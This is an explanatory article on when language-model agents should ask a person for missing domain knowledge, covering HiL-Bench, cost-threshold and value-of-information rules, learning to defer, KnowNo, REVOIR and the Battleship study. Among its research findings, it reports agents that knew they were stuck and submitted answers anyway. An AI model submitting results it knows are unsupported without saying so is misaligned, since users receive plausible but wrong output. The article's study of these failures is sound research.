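# When a language model should ask a person for missing domain knowledge

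## What it means for a model to ask a person during a task

Language models now carry out long tasks with little supervision, searching documents, querying databases, and writing and running code. Some of these tasks depend on knowledge that only a person has, such as a company's own definition of an everyday word or a trick that specialists pick up on the job. A model without that knowledge can guess, keep searching, give up or ask somebody. Research on asking concerns when a question is worth a person's time and what the model should do with the reply.

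Suppose a model with access to a database of Formula 1 races is asked to count the "quick pit stops", but no document it can reach gives a cutoff in seconds. This example comes from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks that each lack several necessary facts. The benchmark adapts questions from BIRD, a public collection of database questions that includes 174 on Formula 1, according to *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026). Public data on the sport usually includes a table of pit stops. The table described in Newell's *Ergast Database User Guide* (2021) gives a duration for every stop, such as 21.783 seconds, but doesn't define "quick".

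A model that guesses will probably draw on general knowledge of the sport. Top teams change four wheels in under three seconds, as Formula 1's *Gone in 1.9 seconds* describes, so three seconds looks like a sensible limit. The query then returns a count of zero or close to it. Three seconds is how long the car stands still, but the recorded durations of twenty seconds or more fit the longer time it spends in the pit lane. A more careful guess is worse in one respect, because it gives a believable count, whereas a zero looks odd. The documentation page *pit stops* lists four sample stops, of 21.992, 28.482, 43.745 and 49.111 seconds. A limit of 25 seconds makes one of them quick, 30 seconds makes two, and 45 seconds makes three. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which limit the model picked.

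By searching, the model can look up the column's units and work out how the durations are spread, but it can't find the limit, which only the person who wants the count knows. (To ensure this, Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap whose answer the model could infer from its materials or guess by luck.) The model can ask for the limit in one sentence, and if the answer is 25 seconds in the pit lane, the rest of the job is a one-line query. But asking takes up a person's attention and delays the task.

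### Terms

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, code or a database. *Inference* means running a trained model on a task, as opposed to training it. *Domain knowledge* means the facts, rules and know-how of a field or organisation.

A *gap* is something the model needs for a correct result but cannot find or work out with the means it has. The limit for "quick" is a gap, but the units of the duration column are not, because the model can look them up. The *expert* is the person who has the missing knowledge, who may not be the user who set the task. For example, a marketing assistant may request the count without knowing what the race engineers call quick.

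*Confidence* is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers can obtain this estimate in several ways, such as asking the model directly or comparing its repeated answers to the same question. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches results. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, each at 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if 80 are correct and overconfident if only 55 are. In the second case, a rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 70%" would never trigger a question, and the agent would give 45 wrong answers.

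Good calibration is not enough for deciding when to ask. An agent that gets 60 of 100 tasks right and reports 60% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the 40 tasks on which it should have asked.

### Kinds of gap

Trinh and colleagues sort the gaps in their tasks into three types. Missing information (42%) is a value that appears nowhere, like the limit for a quick stop or the point at which a school counts as "overcrowded". Ambiguous requests (36%) have several reasonable readings that lead to different results, such as which countries belong to the Middle East. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones, or a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

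Missing and ambiguous information can be hard to tell apart. Trinh and colleagues class "early days of the platform" as ambiguous, although it lacks a cut-off date, much as "quick" lacks a cut-off time. The types are still useful because they call for different questions. For a missing value, the agent needs to ask an open question. For an ambiguous word, it can list the possible meanings and let the person pick, which is less work to answer. For a contradiction, it has to show both statements and ask which one holds, because asking about only one is likely to get a confident but useless reply.

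Gaps also differ in how easily a person can fill them. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) represents the ideal output as f(E, I), where f is the model, E is what the user stated, and I is what the user left out, including assumptions, field conventions and detailed requirements. A model that neither asks nor infers produces only f(E). In the pit-stop task, I is a single number, which anyone who knows it can state in a second.

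Much expertise, though, is practical know-how. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) gives two examples from the video game Minecraft. An agent that tries to mine stone without a pickaxe lacks a rule that a manual would contain. An agent that has made its pickaxe but wanders the surface without finding any stone lacks the practical sense to dig down. Experienced players do this without thinking and seldom write it down. Such know-how is also harder to ask for. The agent in the pit-stop example can name what it needs, but the agent on the surface has only evidence that it is not making progress.

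### Approval, refusal and active learning

Agents also stop for other reasons, such as to get permission for a plan they already have, like deleting a set of records. A "yes" gives the agent no new knowledge of the domain. A person who reads the plan may reply "yes, but use 25 seconds", so an approval step sometimes reveals a gap in the agent's knowledge by accident. But it is a poor substitute for a question, because the person has to notice the agent's assumption without being asked about it, and can do so only if the plan shows it.

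An agent can refuse to answer, which researchers also call abstention, by reporting that it cannot count quick stops. This ends the task, while asking a person keeps it open. Both depend on the agent recognising that its answer may well be wrong, so evidence about abstention is also relevant to asking.

Active learning is a training method in which an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples a model would learn the most from, and people label them. The labels go into the next round of training, while no user waits for an answer to a particular request. When a model asks a person a question at inference, it uses the answer for the current task without changing the model.

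### Six steps at which asking can fail

For a question to help, the agent must notice the gap, decide to ask, word the question, get a reply and apply it. If it will need the answer again, it must also keep it. Small failure rates at each step compound. Suppose each of the first five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The agent would then fill a given gap 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The tasks of Trinh and colleagues contain 3.8 gaps on average, and the agent must fill them all to get a correct result. It would complete about 12% of tasks with four gaps.

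Missing knowledge is hard for a model to notice because a query with an invented limit runs just as smoothly as one with the right limit. In tests from the spring of 2026, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT models mostly failed at this step, building on wrong beliefs without detecting that anything was missing.

An agent can also notice a gap and carry on regardless. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks where the model was free to ask, Trinh and colleagues found that it submitted against its own evidence in 8 of the 20 failures in one class, which is a small sample. Going ahead despite a gap is *under-asking*. The opposite error, *over-asking*, is asking when no answer is needed, which uses up the patience of the people who have to reply.

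The wording of a question also matters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more readily on the database tasks, but Elfeki and colleagues found its questions too vague to get the right information. "Can you clarify the requirements?" is likely to get a general answer. A good question about pit stops would be "Does 'quick' refer to the time standing still or the time in the pit lane, and what is the limit in seconds?" These results are all for older models. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the current leaderboard for the same tasks, the best newer models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6.

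Getting a useful reply is often difficult. The expert may be asleep, may be the wrong person to ask, or may answer firmly and be mistaken. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by using a *simulated expert*, a program (usually another language model) that answers in place of a person. Unlike a real colleague, the simulated expert in HiL-Bench has the exact answer to every gap that the researchers planted.

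An agent can misuse a correct reply. For example, an expert might answer "under three seconds", meaning the time the car is stationary. If the data records a different interval, an agent that copies the figure into its query makes no progress. Or the expert might answer "25", meaning seconds, and the agent might compare 25 with a column in milliseconds.

The last step is remembering the answer. Suppose a colleague asks a week later for the quick stops broken down by team. An agent that starts every task afresh has to ask the expert again. Storing "25 seconds" avoids that interruption, as long as the colleague means the same thing by "quick" and nobody has changed the limit since.

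### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Programs have questioned people in the middle of tasks for about fifty years. The best-known early ones were expert systems, which reason with rules obtained from specialists. One of them, MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on diagnosing and treating serious infections. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects a decade of experiments with it.

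MYCIN had a clear procedure for deciding when to ask, described in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a bacterium. It retrieved the rules, out of about 500, whose conclusions bore on the goal and checked their conditions. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there was suggestive evidence (0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it was *Bacteroides*. When the program had no value for a condition, it first tried to deduce one from other rules and asked the physician only if that failed. If the physician could not answer either, the program ignored the rule and continued with the others. The physician could type "WHY" to see the rule behind a question.

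MYCIN could easily detect gaps because its rules listed every fact that could matter, and any fact without a value was a gap. A language model has no such list, and much of the research on asking is about finding a substitute.

The physician at the keyboard supplied facts about one patient. Specialists had already provided the medical knowledge for the rules, usually through a programmer. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the same book, calls this transfer of expertise into a program *knowledge acquisition*. The Stanford group had already found it to be the bottleneck in DENDRAL, an earlier program that worked out the structure of molecules. The programmer knew little about the field, and the terms a specialist used to explain it to a novice were often inadequate for solving hard problems. Every change then had to pass tests on old and new cases, and if it failed, the specialist and programmer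 had to start again.

A deeper difficulty was that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", as Feigenbaum (1977) wrote in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper's opening example is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. No textbook contained its 55 rules. Engineers drew them out of one lung specialist, using 100 cases and less than 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 further cases, PUFF and the expert agreed roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers defined a match. The bottleneck was evidently avoidable in a narrow field with a willing specialist and plenty of cases.

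The cases seem to have mattered a great deal. Feigenbaum reports that experts' private knowledge came to light when they worked through large numbers of very specific problems. The group applied this idea in a tool called TEIRESIAS, which showed a specialist a diagnosis that he or she disputed, led the specialist back through the reasoning to the faulty step, and recorded a better rule. The collaborating specialists never used the full program routinely. But an agent that asks in the middle of a task gets the main benefit automatically, because its question is already about a concrete case.

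Four current proposals address this problem for language models. The first adds a calculation around the model, which has the agent ask whenever the expected burden of a question is smaller than the expected harm from the errors it would prevent. The second trains models to judge for themselves when to ask, by rewarding questions that address a real gap in their knowledge. According to *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), such a calculation leaves the model unchanged and requires more computation at every turn, while training improves the model itself but has so far relied on examples that may be far from the best way to ask. In the third proposal, the agent works alone until it fails or gets stuck, and only then asks an expert to help it form a new plan. The fourth stores experts' answers so that later tasks can use them without a new question.

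## The case for deciding by comparing expected costs

Under the first of the four proposals, an agent weighs the time a question would take from an expert against the errors the answer may prevent. The language model supplies the probabilities, and a few lines of ordinary code, which can run outside the model, compare the expected costs. The people in charge can check the calculation and, when the expert is busy, give more weight to the expert's time without retraining anything.

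### The asking threshold

Suppose the engineer who knows the limit for a quick pit stop loses 5 minutes to every question, and a wrong count causes 20 minutes of rework for the team. An agent that is 60% confident in its guess has a 40% chance of causing that rework, so acting on the guess would lose 8 minutes on average. That is more than the 5 minutes lost by asking, so the agent should ask. At 90% confidence, acting would lose only 2 minutes on average, so the agent should go ahead.

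In general, let p be the agent's confidence, c the cost of asking and L the loss from an error. Acting costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking an expert who is always right costs c. Asking is cheaper when (1 − p)L > c, which rearranges to

p < 1 − c/L.

The right-hand side is the asking threshold, which in the example is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the threshold is also 75% for a 5-hour question and a 20-hour error. If an error costs twice as much as a question, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% at ten times the cost and 98% at fifty times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) proved in *Act or Escalate?* that, for a perfectly calibrated agent, the threshold given by this formula has a lower expected cost than any other.

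Real experts make mistakes. Suppose the expert is right with probability a, and the agent adopts whatever the expert replies. Asking then costs c plus the expected loss from the expert's own errors, (1 − a)L. It is the better choice when (1 − p)L > c + (1 − a)L, or

a − p > c/L.

The agent should ask only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost ratio. If the expert is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and the costs are the same as before, the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask falls from 75% to 65%. An agent that is 70% confident should therefore consult a perfect expert but not this one. If the expert is right only 75% of the time, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should never ask on a yes-or-no question, because it can be right half the time by tossing a coin.

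The probability a has to be specific to the question being asked. The marketing assistant who requested the count of quick stops may be entirely reliable about which season to cover but no better than the agent at guessing the limit.

### What an answer is worth

An agent can weigh a reply against what it already believes, and sometimes ignore it. A more general calculation, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s, allows for this. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the result from hearing an answer before acting. To compute it, the agent first finds the expected score of its best action now. Then, for each possible answer, it updates its probabilities and finds the expected score of its new best action. It averages these scores, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the first score. The question is worth asking if the difference exceeds the cost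 of asking.

If a request has two possible readings, A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and the agent scores one point for acting on the right one, then acting on A without asking scores 0.70 on average. A perfect reply to a clarifying question would raise the score to 1, so the reply is worth 0.30 points.

Now suppose the reply is right only 80% of the time. The expert will name A with probability 0.62 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), which makes A about 90% likely, and B with probability 0.38, which makes B about 63% likely. Either way, the agent does best to follow the reply, and it scores 0.80 on average. The reply is therefore worth 0.10, which equals a − p and is a third of the value of a perfect reply. If asking takes 0.15 points off the score, it is worthwhile when the reply is certain to be right but not when the reply is right only 80% of the time.

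If the person's answer is right only 60% of the time, an answer of "B" raises the probability of B to only 39%. The agent will choose A whatever the answer is, so it gains nothing by asking.

This is an instance of the general rule that a question has value only if some answer would change the agent's action. Before the agent hears the answer, the probabilities it might hold afterward average out to the ones it holds now, so an action it would take regardless of the answer has the same expected score with or without the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof. It also proves that an agent that picks the best action after each answer can't expect to do worse for having heard it, leaving aside the cost of asking.

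The rule spares the expert some questions that a confidence threshold would trigger. Of the four sample pit stops in the previous section, two took less than 30 seconds and the next fastest took almost 44. An agent may be quite unsure whether "quick" means under 30 or under 40 seconds, but it would count two quick stops either way, so it has no reason to ask. If it is unsure whether the limit is 25 or 30 seconds, the count depends on the answer, so it has a reason to ask.

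*Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly models people's clarification questions as a response to expected regret. In the example with two readings, the expected regret of acting without asking is 0.30, the same as the value of a perfect reply, because the agent loses one point in the 30% of cases where the user meant B.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The threshold predates language models. In 1970 Chow analysed pattern-recognition programs that could decline to classify an item, which is now called the *reject option*. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the program should classify only when it is more than 1 − c confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the cut-off is 0.8. It also points out that the program doesn't need to know whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96,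 since both are above 0.8. An agent that decides by threshold likewise only needs to know whether its confidence is above or below the threshold.

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, no matter who handles the item next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed loss with the loss the next decision-maker would incur, and called the approach *learning to defer*. In one of their examples, a program that detects melanoma is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should make the diagnosis even when its confidence is low. The paper also proves that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every item.

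Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that the best possible rule for this setting is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the program to be right about the item. Their formulation can also include a penalty for each query, and with a constant penalty the rule becomes the a − p rule. They also argued against training the program first and adding the deferral rule later. In their example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of items. A simple program trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on both, whereas one trained together with its deferral rule learns the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert.

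A program that defers hands over the whole decision, while an agent that asks needs only one fact and then finishes the job itself. The engineer who knows the limit for a quick stop may be unable to write the database query. Learning to defer also requires a record of the expert's past decisions on similar items, which an agent new to a company's private vocabulary is unlikely to have.

### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

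Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the idea to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, doesn't need the model's confidence to be calibrated. In the paper's leading example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal.

The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, which yields a probability for each. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* determines which options are plausible enough to keep. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose among them.

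To set the cut-off, Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations and labelled the correct option in each. If the user wants the robot to succeed at least 85% of the time, the basic version of the method uses the highest probability that 341 of the 400 correct options (just over 85%) reach. If that is 0.12, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12 in a new situation. If the plastic bowl gets 0.60 and the metal one 0.30, both remain and the robot asks which to use. If the plastic bowl gets 0.95, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

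A new situation from the same source is as likely as the old ones to have its correct option above the cut-off, so the set contains the correct option at least 85% of the time. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan fails only when the set omits the correct option. Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off slightly so that the 85% guarantee would hold for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the method still reached its target, but the bad probabilities made the robot ask more often, in 86% of trials compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

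In trials with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities summed to a set level, completed 75% but needed help in 81%. Without help, the robot completed 51%. KnowNo still asked about most tasks, but Ren and colleagues had deliberately filled the trials with ambiguous instructions.

KnowNo uses an acceptable rate of failure instead of the cost of an error. People may find that rate easier to state, but it treats all failures alike, so putting a bottle in the wrong bin counts the same as putting metal in a microwave. These failures can count differently in a value-of-information calculation, because it includes a score for each outcome.

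### Tests of value-of-information rules

In 2026 two groups had language models estimate the value of a question directly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for a probability distribution over what the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the distribution as if the user had given that answer. The program then subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts.

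Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule on four tasks: guessing an animal out of 100 (worth 1 point), diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient chats (10 points), choosing flights, and shopping online from vague requests. The competing methods were to ask a fixed number of questions, ask until confidence passed a threshold, leave the choice to the model, or never ask. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers tuned the competitors separately for each condition.

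Its weak spot shows in a series of tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played the two guessing games at different prices per question:

| Cost per question | Score of the value-of-information rule | Score of the best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
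| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The best alternative changes from row to row, which is the main argument for calculating expected costs instead of fixing a threshold in advance. But in the last row, the rule did worse than acting without asking. With accurate probabilities, that should not happen on average, because acting without asking is always one of the options the rule compares. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much its questions would help, which does little harm when questions are a small burden.

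Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a similar system, REVOIR, which also accounts for the user correcting the agent after it has acted. The model proposes five readings of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions and simulates the user's reply to each question under each reading. The cost of a question depends on how many words the user has to read and write.

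In a test on ambiguous factual questions, with a small model (Llama 3.1 8B) and a simulated user, REVOIR scored 0.537 out of 1 for correctness and asked 1.9 questions per conversation. An ordinary agent that decided for itself when to ask scored 0.541 and asked 3.8 questions. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619. In this test, the calculation therefore produced answers about as good as the model's own judgement did, with about half as many questions. A variant that picked questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve the result, asked up to 9 questions and scored no higher.

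The gains were larger on household cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model trained to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. That is sensible if the user can recognise the mistake. But a user would not correct a wrong count of pit stops, for example, because it looks much like a right one.

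Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also came across a strategy that their system doesn't consider, which is to answer several interpretations of a question at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. Answers like this scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. For the pit stops, an agent could similarly report the counts for limits of 25, 30 and 45 seconds and let the reader choose. This also takes some of the reader's attention, but nobody has to wait for a reply.

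### The Battleship study

The cleanest test of the approach uses a game, because the probabilities in a game can be calculated properly. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapted Battleship for two players. A Captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8-by-8 board with at most 40 shots and may ask up to 15 questions. A Spotter, who sees the whole board, can answer only yes or no. Forty-two people played 126 games, and language models then played as Captain on the same boards.

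The researchers' program keeps a large sample of boards that fit everything the Captain has seen. It assumes that the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time, so after each answer it multiplies the weight of the boards that agree by 0.9 and the weight of those that disagree by 0.1, which means no single answer can rule a board out. The language model suggests questions, and the program picks the most informative one. It then reduces the expected chance of a hit after the answer by 5%, and the Captain asks the question only if the result is higher than the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 40% chance now and would have a 50% chance after the answer, the Captain asks, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%. If the answer would raise the chance only to 41%, the Captain shoots, because 0.95 × 41% is about 39%.

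With all of this in place, Meta's Llama 4 Scout improved from 0.367 to 0.764 on a score that combines accuracy with the share of ship squares hit. It won about 82% of its matches against the human games and 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's running cost. Better questions alone added only 0.02 to 0.03 to the scores of Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from using the answers properly to choose shots and from the rule for when to ask. This fits the principle that an answer is valuable only to the extent that it improves the next action.

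Captains using plain Llama 4 Scout asked nearly all their questions at the start. People and GPT-5 asked about 8 questions and kept some for later. GPT-5 also gained little from the added methods for selecting questions and shots, and Grand and colleagues found it too expensive to test with the ask-or-shoot rule. Stronger models may already do something equivalent internally, in which case an external calculation would mostly help cheaper models.

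### Objections

The calculation covers only answers that someone has thought to list. Dong and colleagues gave their system a fixed set of actions and questions, and Grand and colleagues had to write a program that generates legal Battleship boards. Possible time limits in seconds are easy to list. Listing possible tips is harder for the Minecraft agent that wanders the surface without finding stone, because if it could list "dig down" it would hardly need to ask. An unlisted reading has, in effect, a probability of zero. Having the model propose the readings, as in REVOIR, helps with unusual requests, and KnowNo's "option not listed here" can turn an incomplete list into a reason to ask. Neither helps an agent that hasn't noticed anything odd. If it assigns 98% probability to its own mistaken idea of "quick", the calculated value of asking is close to zero, and the calculation favors acting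 on that idea without asking.

Costs are also hard to estimate. Few teams know what a wrong count costs them, and the tenth question in an hour is more annoying than the first, although Dong and colleagues assign both the same cost. The cost of asking also depends on what other tasks are under way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on the same person. A question about one task uses attention that another may need, but an agent with other work to do loses little while it waits for the reply.

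An agent can compare expected costs without knowing the exact ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a question. If an error costs between three and six times as much as a question, the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask lies between 67% and 83%. Anywhere in that range, an agent that is 50% confident should ask and one that is 95% confident should proceed. Any confidence threshold also implies a ratio. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 90% confident behaves as if errors cost ten times as much as questions, even if nobody chose that ratio.

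The most serious problem is that the rule inherits any error in the agent's confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. Suppose an agent overstates its chances by 15 percentage points and uses the 75% threshold. It will really ask only when its chance of being right is below 60%. On a task that it would get right 62% of the time, it goes ahead at an average cost of 7.6 minutes, when a 5-minute question would have settled the matter. (Models left to set their own thresholds vary widely, as the same researchers found.)

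Chow assumed that the program has the true probabilities, but it usually doesn't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of item. An agent could similarly use a stricter threshold for the kinds of task where it tends to be overconfident.

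Such corrections, like KnowNo's cut-off, rely on past cases that resemble the new one. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejection because of ambiguity, where an item could belong to several known classes, from rejection because of novelty, where it is unlike the training data. A confidence threshold suits ambiguity. Missing domain knowledge is often a case of novelty, such as what one racing team means by "quick", for which nobody has 400 labelled examples.

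## The case for training models to judge when to ask

An agent can weigh the expected downsides of asking and not asking only if it notices that it is missing something it needs to know. People who favour training start from this problem. They argue that gaps appear unpredictably during a job, so nobody can list them beforehand or place checkpoints where they will occur. They think the model doing the work is best placed to detect the gaps, and that developers can train it to do so.

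One experiment supports the first part of this view. Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about database tasks. The model asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database and its documentation, but about 11% when it had only the written request. An agent that reads "quick pit stops" may reasonably expect the documentation to define "quick", and has to look to find out that it doesn't. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the request.

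### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, has 300 tasks. Half are database questions from BIRD, and half are coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from large real projects. Trinh and colleagues started with tasks that leading models usually solved when they had all the facts. Annotators then removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts in each task, which made 1,131 gaps. They recorded the right answers in a list that the agent can't see. In one coding task, for example, a parser has to return a fallback value when it fails, but the specification doesn't give the value.

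Each task then qualified only if the reference models solved it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time with all the answers supplied.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare each question with the hidden list. If the question addresses a gap, the tool returns the recorded answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question about two gaps gets the answer to only one of them. In a check against human judgements, the tool accepted 91% of the valid questions, and 97% of the questions it accepted were valid.

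The researchers ran each model under three conditions: without the tool, with all the answers supplied at the start, and with the tool available. A model had three attempts at each task and passed if any attempt was correct.

They also scored the questions themselves. *Question precision* is the share of questions that address a real gap, and *gap recall* is the share of gaps that a question resolves. The combined score is

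Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different gap. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and Ask-F1 is 67%. Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The score doesn't reflect how busy the expert is or how serious an error would be.

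### Results for the first models

All four models that Trinh and colleagues tested in the spring of 2026 did far worse when they had to decide for themselves what to ask:

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved with ask_human | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
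| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Coding tasks | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper's headline range of 4–24% is roughly the mean of the two domains for the worst and best models. (Its text also gives the best scores as 38% and 12%, slightly different from the table.)

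On the database tasks, Claude asked 4.5 questions per task and Gemini asked 6.6. Each resolved about 2.4 of the four gaps in an average task, so Gemini's extra questions didn't help it resolve more. GPT-5.4 asked only 1.7. On the coding tasks, Claude asked slightly more questions than on the database tasks, but only about 1.2 of them per task addressed a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with a standard solution without recognizing it as a gap.

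Success falls much faster than recall because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. If gaps are independent, an agent with 60% recall would resolve all 3.8 gaps in an average task only 14% of the time (0.6 to the power of 3.8). Three independent attempts would raise that to about 36%, which is close to what Claude and Gemini achieved on the database tasks. The estimate fails for GPT-5.4, which solved 17% of these tasks when the same calculation gives less than 1%, probably because its successful questions clustered in certain tasks.

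The same arithmetic makes small improvements in recall valuable. At 80% recall, the chance of resolving every gap in one attempt is 43%, three times as high as at 60%.

### How the models failed

To find out what went wrong, Trinh and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classify more than 3,600 failed attempts.

The GPT models' false beliefs sometimes contradicted the text they were given. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. In another, a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the database, according to the documentation, but GPT-5.4 used it to represent "stable economic conditions". This pattern barely changed when the models had access to ask_human.

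Claude Opus 4.6 tended to explore without finishing. It used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the other models. In 33 of the 40 database failures that involved its use of tools, it never ran the decisive query. With ask_human available, it still didn't run that query in 21 of 30 such failures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most. Without ask_human, it never ran the decisive query in 28 of 50 such failures. With ask_human, this happened in only 3 of 17, but in the other 14 Gemini used a tool incorrectly, for example by searching the wrong column.

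Elfeki and colleagues conclude that each model family needs to learn a different skill, which is a reasonable reading of the database results. Their stronger claim, that each family has a stable pattern across domains, is less convincing because the models' failures looked much more alike on the coding tasks.

### Training with the benchmark's own score

If the problem is judgement, it may be possible to improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Ask-F1 is a poor reward by itself because it is given only at the end of a task, and a model that rarely asks gets almost no signal. Trinh and colleagues therefore split it into parts. Each question that addresses a gap earns 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1. At the end, the model also receives the share of gaps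 it asked about, but no points for solving the task. In the earlier example, three of the five questions each resolve a different one of the four gaps, so the total is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75, or 1.45.

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, on 120 tasks in one domain and tested it on 30 others from each domain. The chart published by Trinh and colleagues gives these results:

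| Tested on | Ask-F1 before training | Ask-F1 after training on the other domain | Ask-F1 after training on the same domain | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after training on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Coding tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

After training, the small model's questions on database tasks were about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro's by this measure. The model also solved more tasks, even though the reward didn't depend on solving them, so the answers it obtained were evidently useful. But the test had only 30 tasks, so a gain of 13 percentage points is about four tasks and a gain of 6 points is about two.

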